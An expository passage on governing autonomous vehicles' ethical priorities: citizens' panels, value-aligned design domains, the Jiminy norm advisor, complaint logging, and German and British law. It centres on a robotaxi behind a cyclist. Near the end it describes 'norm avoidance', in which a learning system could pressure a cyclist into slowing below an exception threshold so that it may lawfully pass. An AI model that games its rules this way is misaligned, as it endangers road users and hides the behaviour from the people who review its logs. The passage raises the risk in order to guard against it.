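The most practical objection is cost. The panel on acoustic sensing cost £23,789.80, excluding staff, of which £11,000 went to the participants at £220 each. The total comes to about £45 an hour for each of the 48 members who attended. At the same rate, the city's panel would cost about £43,000, and the facilitators and engineers would probably cost more than that. A large city could afford this, but a small town could hardly afford a panel for every new service. Towns with similar roads could share a panel, or adopt another city's rules and ask local people only about the differences. The company could also pay through its licence fee, provided that the council commissions the panel.

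Whoever commissions a panel may steer it. The organisers choose the witnesses, write the briefing and decide which scenes to show, and the graph in the British workshops suggests that a single explanation can have a large effect. Trying not to influence people can also backfire. Dalgleish and colleagues first introduced their technology through examples at sea, to avoid shaping members' ideas about its urban uses, and gave the urban examples two weeks later. In the meantime, some members began to suspect a hidden agenda. They had also noticed that everyone came from a few specific postcodes, which were the ones near the cable.

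The city can publish all its materials in advance, let the cycling group and the company each choose a witness, and explain at the start how and why it recruited the members. It can also test for framing by showing half the members each scene first from the passenger's seat and the other half from the bicycle. If the two halves gave different answers at first but similar ones after talking to each other, the discussion would have helped counter the framing. If they still disagreed, the council would know not to rely on that vote. These steps don't fully protect against an organiser who leaves out a whole subject. The panel's right to call its own witnesses is probably the best defence against that.

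Confident speakers can dominate a group even when the organisers are careful. In the acoustic sensing panel, a couple of members said they had grasped the technology quickly, then made inaccurate claims about it that nobody corrected. Their groups deliberated with the wrong facts, although the researchers thought the disruption was minimal. Private written answers help because members commit to a view before they hear the most confident speakers. An engineer who moves between the tables can correct mistakes about the sensors. These measures do less to change who attends. People in lower social grades were underrepresented in the acoustic sensing panel despite quotas and cash payments, and the organisers of the British workshops struggled to find non-drivers in rural Norfolk, partly because of the journey to the venue. Non-drivers are an important group to include in a consultation about transport,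 so organisers could hold the meeting in their village or send a car.

Some critics worry that the pressure to agree will produce a false consensus. People who have spent four Saturdays together may be reluctant to disagree at the end, and a minority of cyclists could accept a gap that frightens them. This is a good reason not to aim for consensus. The city's panel votes by secret ballot, publishes the count and lets the losing side write its own reasons. From a vote of 29 to 11, the council learns that more than a quarter of the members would cross the line to save enough time, which may be useful when it receives complaints about delays. The public may also not share a panel's agreement. Members of France's climate convention broadly agreed with each other, but their agreement won little support from the wider public. A council could put the panel's rules and reasons to a larger survey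 before it adopts them.

Finally, the authority may ignore the result. The French president promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some and weakened others. Ireland's government, by contrast, put abortion to a referendum after its assembly reported, and voters removed the constitutional ban in 2018. Before the lottery, a council can promise to accept or reject each rule the panel proposes, such as the two-metre gap for cyclists, and to give its reasons in writing before the first robotaxi carries a passenger. It shouldn't promise to accept whatever the panel's 40 members recommend, because they are unelected and might ask for something illegal or beyond the vehicle's abilities.

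## Applying and revising the priorities while the vehicle is in service

The panel in the invented city ranked keeping 1.5 metres from a cyclist and not crossing a solid line above any saving of time. It didn't rank these two rules against each other, because the vehicle could follow both by waiting in every scene the panel discussed. Vehicles in service will eventually face a situation where waiting isn't possible. Suppose a robotaxi moves out over a broken line to pass a cyclist, and the line turns solid while the two are side by side. Returning to its lane would bring the robotaxi within 1.5 metres of the cyclist, but staying out, even to brake and drop back, would keep it on the wrong side of a solid line. The panel's rule against crossing the line to save time doesn't cover a vehicle that is already across.

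Nobody can consult the panel in the second or two that remain, but developers can make the situation rare. A robotaxi travelling at 30 km/h gains a little over 4 metres a second on a cyclist riding at 15 km/h. If it must gain 32 metres to get from a safe distance behind the cyclist to a safe distance in front, the pass takes nearly 8 seconds and covers about 64 metres of road. Developers can program the vehicle to start a pass only if it detects at least that much broken line ahead, plus a margin. Applying an incomplete ordering largely means keeping the vehicle in situations that the ordering covers, and arranging beforehand who decides in the others.

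### What the vehicle may decide alone

A vehicle's operational design domain specifies where and when it may drive itself. Rakow and colleagues extend this into a *value-aligned operational design domain* (VODD), which also specifies what the vehicle may sacrifice on its own and when it must pass the decision to somebody else.

A VODD has two parts. The *scope of autonomy* lists the goals that the vehicle may trade against one another and ranks them fully or partially. The *domain* sets the conditions for entering, staying in and leaving it, and the level of confidence the software must reach for each. The exit conditions also specify who or what takes over the decision, such as a driver, a remote operator, an oversight system or another VODD with a different ranking. Rakow and colleagues give an example for a motorway.

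| Part | Motorway example |
|---|---|
| Goals the vehicle may sacrifice | Lower emissions, shorter travel time and smooth traffic flow, all unranked |
| Entering | The vehicle doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| Staying in | It is on the motorway in normal traffic, doesn't plan to leave within 30 seconds, and is still heading for its destination |
| Leaving, first condition | It is 85% confident that the journey will exceed the driver's limit of 20% extra time, so it asks the driver for input |
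| Leaving, second condition | It is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, so it transfers control |

On an hour-long journey, the driver's limit lets the vehicle use up to 12 minutes to lower emissions or let other traffic merge, without asking anybody. Requiring 60 seconds to enter the domain but only 30 to stay in it presumably keeps the vehicle from entering and then immediately leaving.

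The three goals are officially unranked, but only travel time has a limit that prompts a question. A vehicle could favour speed over emissions for the entire journey without reaching any limit. If a city wanted the goals to have equal standing, it would need to add limits for emissions and traffic flow, and decide who should answer the question when a vehicle reaches either one. The driver seems the wrong person to ask about traffic flow, because it affects other people.

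The confidence levels are illustrations, and an engineer couldn't choose real ones without some view of how a driver's peace compares with their time and safety. With only one chance to ask, a vehicle should use a threshold of 85% if a needless question is about 5.7 times as bad as a missed one (0.85 divided by 0.15). A 70% threshold treats a needless handover as about 2.3 times as bad as a missed one, which seems too relaxed if the driver might be asleep. A real vehicle can check again a moment later, so these ratios overstate the weight the thresholds give to not disturbing people.

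For the city's robotaxis, a VODD for following cyclists might let the vehicle trade travel time against energy use and a smooth ride. The vehicle could never reduce the cyclist's gap or cross the solid line on its own. It would stay in the domain as long as the cyclist kept moving and the sensors could measure the gap. The panel had considered only moving cyclists, so its rule against crossing "however long the delay" could hold the vehicle all day behind a broken-down van or a cyclist who had got off and stood in the lane. The developers would therefore make a stationary obstacle an exit condition and send the decision to a remote operator.

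### Handing over in time

Rakow and colleagues distinguish *delegation*, in which someone else becomes responsible for resolving a conflict, from *transfer*, in which that person takes control of the vehicle. For example, a remote operator can tell a robotaxi to take the next left while the vehicle continues to steer itself. In their design, one component estimates the last moment when an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. It also explains the conflict to the person who must resolve it, based on what that person already knows.

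This works well when there is time. Suppose the robotaxi is following the cyclist at 15 km/h, and a junction 250 metres ahead offers another route. The robotaxi will reach the junction in a minute. If it needs the last 30 metres to signal and slow down, the operator has about 53 seconds to answer. The fallback is to keep following the cyclist, which delays the passenger but harms nobody.

A motorway leaves less room for error. At 120 km/h the vehicle covers a kilometre in thirty seconds, and in that time the driver has to look up, understand the problem and take the wheel. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted drivers to get enough warning to regain awareness of the road, because risk rises during a handover. The VODD can't guarantee that warning. If the vehicle is 300 metres from the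 last exit when it first detects a sign saying the motorway is closed, its confidence may rise from almost nothing to 100%, but the driver has only nine seconds before the exit.

A request for input can come too late even when nobody is in danger. By the time the vehicle estimates an 85% chance that the journey will take over 20% longer than planned, it may have passed the last junction with a faster route. The driver can then only accept the delay. Asking while a faster route is still available would be more useful, even if the delay is less certain.

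When no operator responds, the vehicle follows a preset fallback, so whoever writes the fallback is setting a priority. A consultation could easily miss fallbacks because they look like engineering details. The city's panel should see which decisions the vehicle refers to the operator and what it does when the operator is busy.

### Requiring a value to prevail for part of the journey

When a VODD leaves goals unranked, the vehicle repeatedly chooses among them and may neglect the same one every time. Rakow and colleagues suggest preventing this with *goal patterns*, which specify how often, or under which conditions, a value must prevail. One example is their rule that environmental concerns come first for more than half the distance. A council evenly split between emissions and travel time could accept such a pattern as a compromise, and an inspector could use the vehicle's records to check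 whether it was followed.

The pattern needs careful wording. Suppose a vehicle drives 40 kilometres. On 24 of them, heavy traffic dictates its speed, so putting emissions first makes no difference. On the other 16, it drives as fast as the law allows. An operator could report that the vehicle's driving was consistent with putting emissions first for 60% of the distance, although it never slowed down to reduce them. If the pattern counted only stretches where emissions and travel time conflicted, the vehicle would have to put emissions first on more than eight of those 16 kilometres.

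It also matters whether the pattern applies to each journey or to the whole fleet. Robotaxis could meet a fleet-wide pattern mostly by driving slowly when they are empty, which is rather good for emissions because no passenger is waiting. Cyclists need a pattern based on conditions instead of a share of the distance, such as one that requires the wider gap on every pass in wet weather.

### The Jiminy advisor

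A VODD requires people to agree beforehand on at least part of a ranking. The Jiminy advisor instead keeps each stakeholder's rules separate in the software and looks for an agreement when a situation arises.

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) encode each stakeholder's views as norms, which are if-then rules that create obligations, grant permissions as exceptions to obligations, or define one thing as counting as another. The software applies these norms to the facts it observes, and each chain of reasoning from facts to a conclusion is an *argument*. In *formal argumentation*, arguments form a network in which some defeat others. The software can accept an argument only if it rejects every argument that defeats it. There is a dilemma when the software can accept different sets of arguments that lead to conflicting obligations.

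Their main example is a smart speaker in a Norwegian home that picks up information about a grave danger to society.

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Household | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger should report it. |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects a possible danger should collect data without asking permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally. |
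| Law | The device should comply with the law. A company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. |

The software first evaluates each stakeholder's norms separately. The household's two norms conflict, and under the example's definitions the argument for privacy defeats the argument for reporting, so the household wants privacy. The manufacturer wants to collect data without permission, and the law requires compliance. These three positions all conflict with one another, so the software goes through three further stages.

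| Stage | What the software does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Relating the arguments | Puts everyone's arguments into one network and works out which defeat which | Two options: collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| Combining the norms | Builds new arguments from different stakeholders' norms, so that the manufacturer's registration triggers the law's GDPR requirement | Three options: comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger; collect data and report the danger; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
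| Deciding whose view prevails | Puts the law above the manufacturer because the device collects data, and above the household because there is a danger | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the danger |

Without the danger, the last rule would put the household above the law. Liao and colleagues point out that combining the norms made matters worse here, but can also settle a dilemma. In their variant, the law permits a company doing business legally in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Once the software combines this with the manufacturer's registration, the only option left is to comply with the law and report the danger, so nobody has to decide whose view prevails.

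The same could happen behind a cyclist. In an invented case, one of the highway authority's norms requires vehicles to stay on their own side of a solid line, and another lets them cross it to pass a slow-moving obstruction. The operator's norm is to move out if waiting would take more than two minutes. This conflicts with the authority's prohibition on crossing, and relating the arguments doesn't settle which prevails. A cycling group has supplied a definition that counts a cyclist riding at less than 10 mph as a slow-moving obstruction. When the software combines the norms, this definition triggers the authority's exception, which defeats its prohibition, and the vehicle may move out.

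That is fine if the cycling group wrote the definition. If the operator wrote it, any cyclist slower than 20 mph might count as an obstruction, which would widen an exception the authority meant to keep narrow. Liao and colleagues suggest that in sensitive applications, the software could stop at the first stage that resolves the dilemma, partly because this might avoid mixing one stakeholder's norms with a rival's judgments. Stopping early wouldn't help here, because the software resolves this dilemma by combining the norms. The authority would have to define the terms used in its own exceptions.

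The encoding can also miss a conflict, because Liao and colleagues define conflicts only between pairs of conclusions. Suppose the cyclists' norm forbids the close pass, the authority's forbids the wide pass and the operator's forbids waiting. Any two of these prohibitions leave one manoeuvre open, so no pair conflicts. The software would find no dilemma and recommend obeying all three, which is impossible. Engineers could avoid this by making each norm recommend a manoeuvre instead of forbidding one. But cyclists who only wanted to rule out the close pass would then have to choose between two manoeuvres they find equally acceptable.

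### Who wrote the last rule

In the speaker example, the rule about whose view prevails determined the outcome, while the earlier stages only rearranged the options. Liao and colleagues say in a footnote that the source of such rules depends on the domain, and that they assume the rules are given. They include a check to stop a stakeholder from using its own opinion to activate a preference for itself, but the check offers no protection if a stakeholder wrote that preference.

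An earlier version of the design relied on a similar assumption. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The law's norms favour calling the police, while those of the parents and the manufacturer oppose it. The software chooses between the two sides using a ranking of values that is given as part of the example, with legality first and health last. This ranking alone doesn't determine the choice. The software calls the police if it compares the two sides by their highest-ranked value, but they tie if it compares them by their lowest-ranked value, because that value is health on both sides.

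According to the 2019 paper, certification authorities would supply the values and their order when they approve a system for the market. These authorities could at least be held accountable for the choice. In the city, a rule might let the highway authority's norms prevail on road markings and the cyclists' norms prevail on distance. This rule would matter more than any single norm, so the council should write and publish it rather than leave it to the engineer who connects the parts. The council should also collect everyone's norms before publishing any, because a stakeholder who reads the others' norms before submitting its own may gain an unfair advantage, as the 2019 paper notes.

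### Deadlines and outdated norms

Each stage adds arguments or changes which arguments defeat which, and the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially. For time-critical applications such as self-driving vehicles, Liao and colleagues suggest running the stages in order until a deadline and then using the result so far. They expect later stages to improve the recommendation. In the speaker example, stopping after the norms are combined would leave three options instead of two. A deadline could also cause two robotaxis with identical norms to treat a cyclist differently because one had a faster processor.

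The city could avoid this by running the software beforehand on many possible scenes and loading only the results into the vehicles. In an extended abstract, Liao, Pardo and colleagues cite changes in stakeholders over a system's lifetime as a reason not to resolve everything before deployment. If the norms stay separate, engineers can add or remove a stakeholder, and anyone can trace which stakeholder supported which decision. These are good reasons for the council to keep the norms separate in its records, but the vehicle doesn't need to do the reasoning while it is behind a cyclist.

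Separate norms still go out of date. The 2019 paper assumed that stakeholders' values would stay the same while the system was in use. The 2023 design lets people amend the norms offline, but somebody has to notice the need. Suppose a cycling group agrees to a gap of 1.5 metres, and over the next few years many of its members start carrying children on cargo bikes. They now want 2 metres, but every robotaxi keeps applying the old figure in the group's name. With an expiry date, the council would have to ask the group again. The old limit should stay in force until the group replaces it, so that cyclists are never left without one.

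### Negotiating while the system runs

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that systems should learn and negotiate people's ethical preferences during operation, because these preferences differ between people, change over time and depend on context. They object that the Jiminy approach relies on predefined rules. Under their proposal, designers would specify how the system gathers and updates preferences, and leave *soft ethics*, a term from philosophy, to be worked out later.

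The philosopher Luciano Floridi separates hard ethics, the limits that law, regulation and safety impose, from soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. Autili and colleagues would let the system negotiate only the soft part. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must obey aviation rules, but it can balance the quality of its data against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby. The right balance may change with local opinion or with the season, for example when animals are nesting.

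They acknowledge that they offer no concrete solution, and instead describe three challenges and ten research questions. The first challenge is uncertainty, because people's preferences are partly unknown and even a clearly stated one can have several reasonable interpretations. The second is conflict between values that have no common measure. The third is negotiation, which must reach an agreement, stay within the hard limits and leave a record that an auditor can check. Their questions include how a system can update preferences from feedback without letting people manipulate it or invading their privacy, and how people affected only indirectly can take part without making the process unworkable.

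That last question is hardest to answer for a robotaxi. The passenger can negotiate through an app and the operator through a server, but the cyclist has neither. If the software negotiated the gap between the vehicle and the cyclist on the road, it would have to guess what the cyclist wanted. Autili and colleagues recognise that choosing the participants and the negotiating procedure is an ethical matter. The city could include the minimum gap among the hard limits and let the software negotiate matters such as the smoothness of the ride, which mostly concern the people inside.

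Negotiation also suits the drone better because it can adjust its flight paths over weeks, while a robotaxi behind a cyclist has only seconds to act. A robotaxi service might also negotiate over weeks, for instance about how slowly its cars should drive past a school during exams, but that starts to resemble an ordinary consultation with software recording the discussion.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a more modest approach. Engineers turn ethical requirements into SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural matters. While the system runs, an enforcement mechanism keeps its behaviour within those rules, which only people can change. In the robotaxi, the mechanism would check each planned path against the agreed gap and replace any path that came too close.

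### Complaints, logs and new consultations

To revise the priorities sensibly, people need to know how the existing ones are working. Rakow and colleagues propose that vehicles log what happens around them and that anyone be able to flag behaviour they dislike, at the time or later. Developers would then compare the complaint with the log and look for the value conflict behind it.

In their example, a cyclist reports feeling intimidated by a close pass. Distance and speed alone may not explain why, so developers have a better chance of finding the cause if the log also includes the lighting, the state of the road and any splashing. The conflict model helps them decide what to log, but it misses any factor that nobody included. Developers can start logging splash water after a complaint, but they still won't have that data for the pass that prompted it.

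If the vehicles don't record road conditions, the company can miss a problem, as these invented figures show. In one month, the city's robotaxis pass 20,000 cyclists, always leaving the agreed gap of 2 metres, and the company receives 40 complaints. That is one for every 500 passes, which looks like a normal level of complaints. But if 4,000 of the passes were on wet roads and led to 30 of the complaints, the rate was 7.5 per thousand in the wet and about 0.6 per thousand in the dry, a twelvefold difference. This would suggest that 2 metres isn't enough in the wet, or that the vehicles should slow down for standing water. To calculate these rates, the company needs a record of the road surface for every pass, including the 19,960 that drew no complaint.

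The people who complain are also unrepresentative. Many cyclists won't know which company to contact, and someone who gives up cycling because of the robotaxis may never tell anybody. The council could stop a random sample of cyclists at the roadside each season and ask about their last encounter. It should be wary of passenger ratings, which are much easier to collect. Rakow and colleagues suggest that user feedback could later refine the order of unranked goals in a VODD. If the users are mostly passengers, travel time could gradually move to the top of that order without anyone deciding that it should.

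Not every complaint calls for a new consultation. If a robotaxi passes a cyclist at 1.2 metres, it has broken a clear rule set by the panel, and the company has to repair the vehicle. If it passes at 1.5 metres, as the panel asked, and the cyclist is still frightened, the rule itself may be wrong. The council could agree before the service starts on which kinds of complaint would trigger a new consultation.

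| What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|
| A vehicle breaks an agreed rule | The company finds and fixes the fault |
| Complaints about passes that followed every rule exceed two per thousand in any road condition | The panel meets again to review that rule |
| Remote operators fail to answer in time in more than 1% of requests | The company changes the exit conditions and shows the panel the new fallback |
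| The same unforeseen conflict occurs ten times | Developers turn it into a scene for the panel |
| A law, a road layout or the kind of bicycle people ride changes substantially | The council asks the affected stakeholders to confirm or amend their norms |
| Two years pass without a review | The council draws a new panel |

The numbers are arbitrary, but it is better to debate them before anyone knows who will look bad under them. The fourth row draws on the database of unresolved and novel conflicts that Rakow and colleagues want each vehicle to keep, partly so that rule-making authorities can improve the rules. The last row guards against the possibility that people stop complaining because they no longer expect an answer.

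### Software with no ranking to edit

If the panel raises the wet gap from 2 metres to 2.5, an engineer can find and change that number in hand-written rules. Software that learned to drive from recordings, rewards or human feedback may contain no such number. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis that builds on Jiminy, points out that these learning methods don't guarantee what the system has learned. It may favour some norms over others when they conflict, and its developers may have no reliable way to find out.

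The developers could retrain the software with examples of wider passes, but that might also change its behaviour at junctions. They could also add a separate check that rejects any path with a gap below 2.5 metres. Such a check works for limits that the vehicle can measure but does much less to enforce a ranking of priorities, because it only removes options, and the learned software still selects from the remaining paths using criteria that nobody wrote down.

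Alcaraz combines the two approaches by using advisors that reason with explicit norms to supervise a learning system, and tests this combination in simulated taxi environments. Because the norms must be explicit, people often have to write them by hand. Listing the reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that restore it, can be even harder, so the thesis also proposes an algorithm to extract these reasons automatically.

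It also identifies a problem it calls *norm avoidance*, in which a learning system exploits loopholes in its norms, much as other systems exploit a badly designed reward. A robotaxi could do this with the exception for slow cyclists. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 11 mph, just too fast for the exception to apply. If the robotaxi drives close behind, the cyclist may become nervous and slow to 9 mph, and the robotaxi may then legally cross the line. A system that learns by trial and error could learn this tactic without any developer intending it, and the log would show a lawful pass with a generous gap.

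The council can ask the company to rerun the panel's scenes on every new version of the software and publish any answers that changed. This would catch a robotaxi that had started to squeeze past cyclists in scene A, even if no one could explain why. It would miss the trick with the slow cyclist unless one of the scenes started with a cyclist who is riding at 11 mph and reacts to the vehicle behind.

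## Who can make the priorities binding

The invented council could hold a robotaxi company to the panel's rules because it could refuse to let the service start. Many real councils can't do that. The power to approve vehicles may belong to a ministry, a state agency or an international forum, and whoever holds it decides whether a two-metre gap is binding.

### Germany's ranking of human life above property

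Germany's ranking began as advice from a commission that the federal transport minister appointed. The commission first met in September 2016 and reported in June 2017. *Automated and Connected Driving* (Ethics Commission, 2017) lists 14 members, with the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio as chair. Most of the others were academics or lawyers, but the commission also included a Catholic bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, and the heads of the national automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. No member came from a cycling or pedestrian group. The commission held five plenary meetings, rode in test vehicles and questioned nine outside experts, including a managing director of the car industry's association. Its account of this work mentions no public hearing.

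The commission wrote 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life first when danger is unavoidable, so a vehicle must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the same rule.

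Those last two parts of rule 9 are hard to reconcile, because a vehicle with a general policy of reducing injuries will sooner or later steer towards one person instead of two. One can argue that a policy chosen before anyone knows who will be in danger lowers everybody's risk, including the eventual victim's, whereas deciding on the spot to kill one person to save two treats that person as expendable. The commission limits such choices by adding that people who help to create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice those who don't. It concedes in rule 8 that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

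These rules had no legal force. Germany's federal government responded with a plan of measures (Bundesregierung, 2017) and in 2021 put a bill on autonomous driving to parliament. The resulting act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which lists what a vehicle's equipment must be able to do. The vehicle must follow traffic rules without a driver's help and must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must account for the importance of each, with human life highest. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

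This is a mandatory ethics setting, though a limited one. The act leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its protection for people who didn't create the risk. Section 1e therefore doesn't settle whether a manufacturer may program a vehicle to hit one person instead of two. The constitution may restrict that choice. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because the law treated the passengers as mere objects. But that case was about killing by the state, so a court would have to decide how far it applies to a company's software.

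Elected politicians hardly changed the ranking. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a paper from the chamber that represents the German states, lists several pages of changes that the Bundestag, the elected chamber, made before it passed the bill on 20 May 2021. In the item that contains the ranking, the Bundestag replaced two words, for grammatical reasons. Its members may have agreed with the ranking, but the text shows no sign of an argument over the commission's choices before they became law.

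The ranking appears to have stood since then. The Bundestag passed another amendment to the Road Traffic Act on 26 March 2026. Its late changes to that bill, listed in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), concern matters such as parking and digital driving licences and do not change section 1e. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, describes the bill itself as simplifying the terms for vehicles in which a driver must still be ready to take over.

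### What German law requires behind a cyclist

Germany's traffic code was written for human drivers, but it settles the cyclist case more firmly than anything the commission wrote. The ranking of life above property doesn't help here, because the scenario assumes that nobody gets hurt. The code requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in a built-up area and 2 metres elsewhere, and it forbids crossing a solid line. If the lane is too narrow for that gap, the vehicle can't legally pass the cyclist, either within the lane or by crossing the line. Section 1e requires the vehicle to follow traffic rules, so it has to wait.

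The act also covers a vehicle that can't continue without breaking the law, for instance when it is stuck behind a broken-down van. The vehicle must enter a minimal-risk condition, stopping in the safest place it can find and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervisor), a person who monitors the vehicle remotely. Under the version the Bundestag passed, the supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the vehicle's data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic.

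This closely resembles the exit condition that the developers wrote for the invented city's robotaxis. It ranks road safety above obeying the solid line, and obeying the line above saving the passenger time, and it has a person check the exception. But these provisions don't set a deadline for the supervisor, so an operator that employs too few supervisors can still keep a passenger and the traffic behind the car waiting.

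One of the Bundestag's additions helps road users enforce their rights. According to the Bundesrat's list, third parties may demand the data that a vehicle's keeper has stored if they need it for a legal claim over an accident involving that vehicle. A cyclist whom the vehicle knocks down can therefore find out how close it came. The right depends on a provision about death, injury and damage to property, so if the vehicle only frightened the cyclist, she can complain but the company can withhold the measurements.

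Changing the ranking takes an act of the federal parliament. Local influence comes through the approval of operating areas. The competent federal or state authority, or a federal company for some trunk roads, must approve any area where a vehicle drives itself. An authority that can refuse an area has some bargaining power over how vehicles behave there. However, section 1e doesn't explicitly empower it to rank comfort, law and time, and the authority isn't necessarily the city whose streets are affected.

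### Great Britain's statement of safety principles

Britain puts its principles in a separate document that is easier to revise than a statute. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State, in practice the transport secretary, to prepare a statement of the principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Parliament required these principles to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain that are safer with those vehicles than without them.

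The act also requires the minister to consult organisations that, in the minister's view, represent road users, the cause of road safety, and businesses that make or operate these vehicles. The minister chooses the organisations within each category. "Road users" is a single category, so consulting a motoring organisation could satisfy it, even though its members and cyclists may want opposite things from an overtaking vehicle. People who drive for a living and local councils have no categories of their own.

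The first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament vote for it, and until then the minister can't authorise any vehicle under the act. To revise it later, the minister must consult again and lay the new version before Parliament, but that version takes effect after 40 days unless one of the Houses votes against it. A controversial change could therefore pass because nobody organised a vote, but the government could also correct a rule that turned out to frighten cyclists without waiting for parliamentary time.

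The government went further than the act requires. It ran a call for evidence from June to September 2025 and commissioned the workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Acle. On 17 June 2026 it published a draft and invited comments from anyone, with or without technical expertise. According to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), people had until 9 September to reply. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

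1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. operate only within the limits it was designed for;
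10. suit the territory where it will operate.

The paper numbers the principles but doesn't rank them. The minister must have "particular regard" to all ten when deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. This is weaker than a duty to reject any vehicle that falls short on one of them. The list is only a proposal until both Houses approve a statement. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* set out a plan to have the more detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027.

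### How high to set the standard

The main dispute so far has been over how safe the vehicles must be. The Law Commissions, independent bodies that spent four years reviewing the law, consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

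The draft would hold the vehicles to the standard of careful and competent drivers. In the 2025 call for evidence, some respondents had called that standard unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and that a higher one wouldn't match the international rules then in preparation. The consultation paper gives much the same reasons as industry did, and adds that a higher standard would delay vehicles that might save lives.

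That argument is serious because, if the vehicles would be safer than most drivers, each year of delay leaves people exposed to drivers the vehicles would have replaced. The paper cites research by Waymo on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The government acknowledges that these results come from one operator and may not apply to other operators or to Britain. The results also count only crashes that cause injuries, so a fleet could match them while passing every cyclist closely enough to put some of them off cycling.

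The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against it for now. Early British fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they meet such a target, and collision figures are only available once vehicles are on the road. The draft therefore describes behaviour that examiners can test before then. This is better for the cyclist, because a testing agency can measure a passing gap on a closed road in an afternoon, but the draft doesn't yet specify how wide the gap should be.

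### Safety for all, and for those most at risk

Principles 6 and 7 come closest to specifying who may bear a risk for whose benefit. In 2025 the government suggested a principle of fairness between groups such as cyclists and pedestrians, and most respondents supported it. The consultation paper firmly states that better overall safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group, but Principle 6 is weaker. It says a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

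For example, suppose a region has 1,000 road injuries a year, 200 of them to cyclists. Self-driving vehicles prevent 300 injuries to other people but cause ten more to cyclists, so total injuries fall by 29% while injuries to cyclists rise by 5%. Under the government's stated view, this isn't acceptable, because other people's gain in safety comes with more harm to cyclists. Under principle 6, it is acceptable if a 5% increase counts as proportionate, but the draft provides no way to tell whether it does. A cycling organisation that wants the stronger protection should ask for the word "disproportionate" to be removed.

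The paper gives two versions of principle 7. In one, vehicles should take particular care around "vulnerable road users", a recognised class of people. In the other, which appears in the draft statement, they should take particular care around those most at risk in a collision. This group depends on how badly a crash would hurt someone, so it might include the driver of a small, old car. In both versions, vehicles should be "considerate" around cyclists. That word is the closest the ten principles come to protecting a cyclist who is frightened but unhurt, and how much it protects them depends heavily on how an examiner interprets it.

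Under Principle 10, any data about human driving should come from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in comparable places. A developer who trains a vehicle on data from a town where drivers habitually squeeze past bicycles would have trouble meeting this standard. The rule is sensible, but it also involves deciding that some people's driving shouldn't count as a model.

### What an unranked list leaves open

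Suppose the cyclist is riding at 12 mph on a British road with a solid line. That is just too fast for the exception that lets drivers cross the line to pass a cyclist at 10 mph or less. The Highway Code advises leaving at least 1.5 metres when passing cyclists at up to 30 mph, and the lane is too narrow for that. An examiner could score the three manoeuvres against principles 1 and 7 like this, with invented scores and higher numbers for worse violations:

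| Action | Principle 1: law and Highway Code | Principle 7: consideration for the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 0 | 1 |
| Close pass | 1 | 3 |
| Wide pass | 2 | 0 |

The close pass is worse than following on both principles, so the list rules it out without any ranking of the principles. The passenger's meeting can't justify it, because none of the ten principles covers journey time. Following and the wide pass each do better than the other on one principle, so the list doesn't determine which is preferable, just as the rulebook didn't settle the choice for the city that couldn't rank comfort against law.

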